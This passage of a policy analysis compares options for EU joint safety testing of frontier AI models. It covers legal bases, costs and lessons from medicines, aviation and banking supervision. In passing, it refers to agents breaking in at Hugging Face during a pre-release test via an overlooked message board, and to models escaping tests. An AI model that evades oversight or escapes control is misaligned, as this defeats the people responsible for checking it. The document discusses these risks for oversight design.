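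Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that the EU had to go beyond studies and ministerial statements. Tanács noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just made similar suggestions, including involving outside experts in development and testing. But Tanács considered voluntary company pledges insufficient, and also wants the EU to act as one and seek an international agreement.

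The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of the argument, because it happened during a pre-release test. But OpenAI's own staff were present and still overlooked the agents' message board. A few outsiders would do better only if they could read the logs themselves and had time to search for problems that nobody had reported.

Under the Act, the Commission can already send experts to evaluate a model on the market, but it needs grounds for each evaluation and cannot station a team permanently. The exemption for research and development rules out most of the rest of Hungary's plan. A power to stop a training run would need a new law that sets out the grounds for stopping it, the company's right to be heard and a quick route to a judge. If FAST were a body outside the Commission, its power to stop "risky" models would also have to satisfy *Meroni*.

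Most leading developers are American, and EU officials have no powers of entry in the United States. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe. It does something similar with medicines. Inspectors from member states visit factories in India and other countries, and a factory that fails can lose the right to supply the EU. But that factory would lose sales of the drugs it makes, whereas a developer could use an experimental model internally for years without offering it to anyone. The EU could then only threaten to block sales of the company's other products.

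A team that works beside a company's engineers every day might also learn less if it could stop their project, because the engineers would be more careful about what they told it. It would be better for the team to report its findings and for officials in Brussels to decide whether to stop the project, with a deadline as short as the one for failing banks. The officials would also be accountable for mistakes. If a training run uses €2 million of computing a day (an invented figure), mistakenly halting it for ten days wastes up to €20 million. Halting it ten days too late could do far more damage if the model has escaped by then.

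### Standards written by the developers

Some developers would prefer to write more of the rules themselves. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to deal with cybersecurity risks. Both companies also want more coordination on the pace of development, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

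There is a good case for letting developers design the test methods. They can revise a test much faster than a standards committee can, and they often know best how their models fail. Any of the four designs could adopt an industry test once a public laboratory had tried it on a model with a known fault. The case does not extend to pass marks, because companies that set them would decide how much risk everybody else has to accept.

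The American approach relies even more on the companies. At the end of September, leading AI firms signed a "morally binding" accord on self-regulation at the White House, according to Euronews' *Vezető AI- és techcégek „erkölcsileg kötelező” önszabályozási egyezményt kötöttek a Fehér Házban* (2026). A moral obligation gives public testers no right of access, and a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

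Coordinating the pace of development could also conflict with EU competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit production or technical development. An agreement that made everyone safer might qualify for an exception, but companies would want the Commission's assurance first.

### What medicines, aircraft and banks can teach

The EU already runs joint assessments in other fields. A company that wants to sell a new cancer medicine in all member states applies to the European Medicines Agency. A committee with members from every country appoints two members to lead the assessment, and teams from their national agencies examine the evidence. The committee has 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine in all 27 countries.

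The funding arrangement is the most useful part for AI. The company pays the European agency, which pays the national teams, and the company doesn't choose its assessors. A team therefore doesn't lose customers by being strict, as a notified body might. The AI Office could commission national institutes on similar terms.

This approach is limited by how long it takes. At the rate of 12 major model releases a year assumed earlier, developers would release about seven more models during the 210 days. The national teams also mostly review the company's own clinical trials, so if an AI regime copied them exactly, evaluators would read developers' test reports carefully but run few tests.

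In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency in Cologne certifies aircraft designs, and national authorities check individual aircraft and most airlines. The AI Act similarly has the European Commission supervise models and national authorities supervise most systems. But the aviation agency also inspects the national authorities to see whether they apply the rules properly. An AI counterpart could require every national authority to take part in proficiency tests and follow up with those that do badly.

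The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on somebody else's approval. The European agency had largely relied on the American regulator when it accepted the aircraft, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Faulty flight-control software played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The European agency then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021. A network of AI institutes could repeat this mistake if 26 of them accepted a report that rested mainly on the developer's own tests.

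The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014 and now covers more than 100. A joint team of ECB staff and national supervisors oversees each bank. The team's coordinator generally doesn't come from the bank's home country and normally changes after three to five years. The same rules would suit AI evaluators who spend long periods with one company. For example, an Italian could lead the team for Mistral, with French specialists as members.

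However, the teams get much of their authority from the ECB's power to withdraw the licence a bank needs to operate. Developers of general-purpose models need no licence, so a joint team would have to rely on fines and on the power to take a model off the market. The ECB also has a stronger legal basis than an AI agency would. The EU treaties name the ECB as an institution and expressly allow member states to give it tasks in banking supervision, but no treaty article does the same for AI.

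### Partners outside the EU

Europe depends on foreign companies for the models it would test. Experts consulted by the European Commission's AI Office found that development of the most advanced models is concentrated overseas and that less advanced ones are an imperfect substitute (*AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*). *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) treats guaranteed access to the most capable AI as crucial, and focuses on access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

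The strategy has some credibility because its contributors worked in a personal capacity, without money or direction from companies, governments or EU institutions. Industry experts could comment but had no vote or veto. One of its authors presented it to the AI Board on 18 November. The dependence it describes matters for joint testing because the more hospitals and ministries rely on a model, the more they need to know about its faults, but the harder it becomes for the EU to ban it. To restrict a widely used model, the Commission would therefore need test results strong enough to convince the model's users as well as a court.

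Britain is probably the closest partner for such tests. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and pledged closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries. That cooperation could include joint evaluations, though it would not have to.

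Thurnherr and colleagues consider joint work most suitable when it involves little sensitive information, when the matter is urgent, or when neither side could do it alone. But a dangerous ability in a new model would often be both urgent and highly sensitive. They also note that the British institute handles companies' confidential information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that lets British testers in voluntarily might stop doing so if their findings went to an office that can fine it. The institute and the AI Office could avoid this by sharing test methods and published results freely, and confidential results only with the developer's consent. In an emergency, the AI Office could use its own powers to demand access to the model and repeat the British test.

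Political cooperation with the United States has become harder. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. The US government now opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hinder innovation, and Uuk reports that Donald Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Virkkunen has pursued it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Technical work can continue meanwhile, because the American institute and the AI Office belong to the same international network of testers.

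Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed the initiative, and the EU backs it. Such a body could compare incidents across continents and notice, for example, that agents from different developers were escaping from tests in the same way. It could not replace European tests, because it would need its own rights of access to examine models, and nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. Without those two countries' cooperation, it would depend on public information and what its members chose to share.

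Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. An AI board with similar powers could get countries to use the same tests, but each country would still decide whether to restrict a model.

### The designs compared

The costs in the table cover only staff, at the €150,000 a year per person assumed earlier. Two laboratories for each kind of risk would need about 33 people, whether they worked for national institutes or for the AI Office, so either design would cost about €5 million a year. A separate agency would need the same testers and perhaps 25 more people for its own administration, for a total of 58 people and about €8.7 million a year. Teams of six at ten developers would need 60 people and cost €9 million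 a year. If evaluators had to move on after two years, the EU would also have to find 30 replacements a year.

Even the most expensive design would cost little compared with what developers spend, so money is a weak reason to choose one over another. The number of qualified people is a stronger constraint, because all four designs would recruit from the same small group. The AI Office and the national institutes can combine their designs under current law, with the Office obtaining access to a model and the institutes supplying testers.

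| | National institutes | Stronger AI Office | Separate EU agency | EU teams in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest proposal | Virkkunen's call for closer cooperation | Voss; the open letter to EU leaders | Parliament's position of 2023 | Hungary's FAST |
| Legal basis | Present Act if voluntary; new law for a duty to accept reports | Present Act | New law with precise powers, because of *Meroni* | Present Act for single evaluations of released models; new law for the rest |
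| Independence | Hard for a company to influence, but governments may protect their own developers | Exposed to the Commission's trade and industrial policy | Further from trade policy, but governments sit on the board | At risk from daily contact with the company |
| Speed | Quick to start, slow when results conflict | Depends on hiring | About six and a half years, if it takes as long as the money-laundering authority | Slow to legislate for, but could give the earliest warnings |
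| Access to models | By consent, or as the Commission's experts | Can demand access to released models | As much as the new law grants | Deepest, and possible before release |
| Staff cost a year | About €5 million | About €5 million | About €8.7 million | About €9 million |
| National expertise | Stays in national institutes | On loan, if national authorities agree | Could pay national teams, as in medicines | Needs long secondments |
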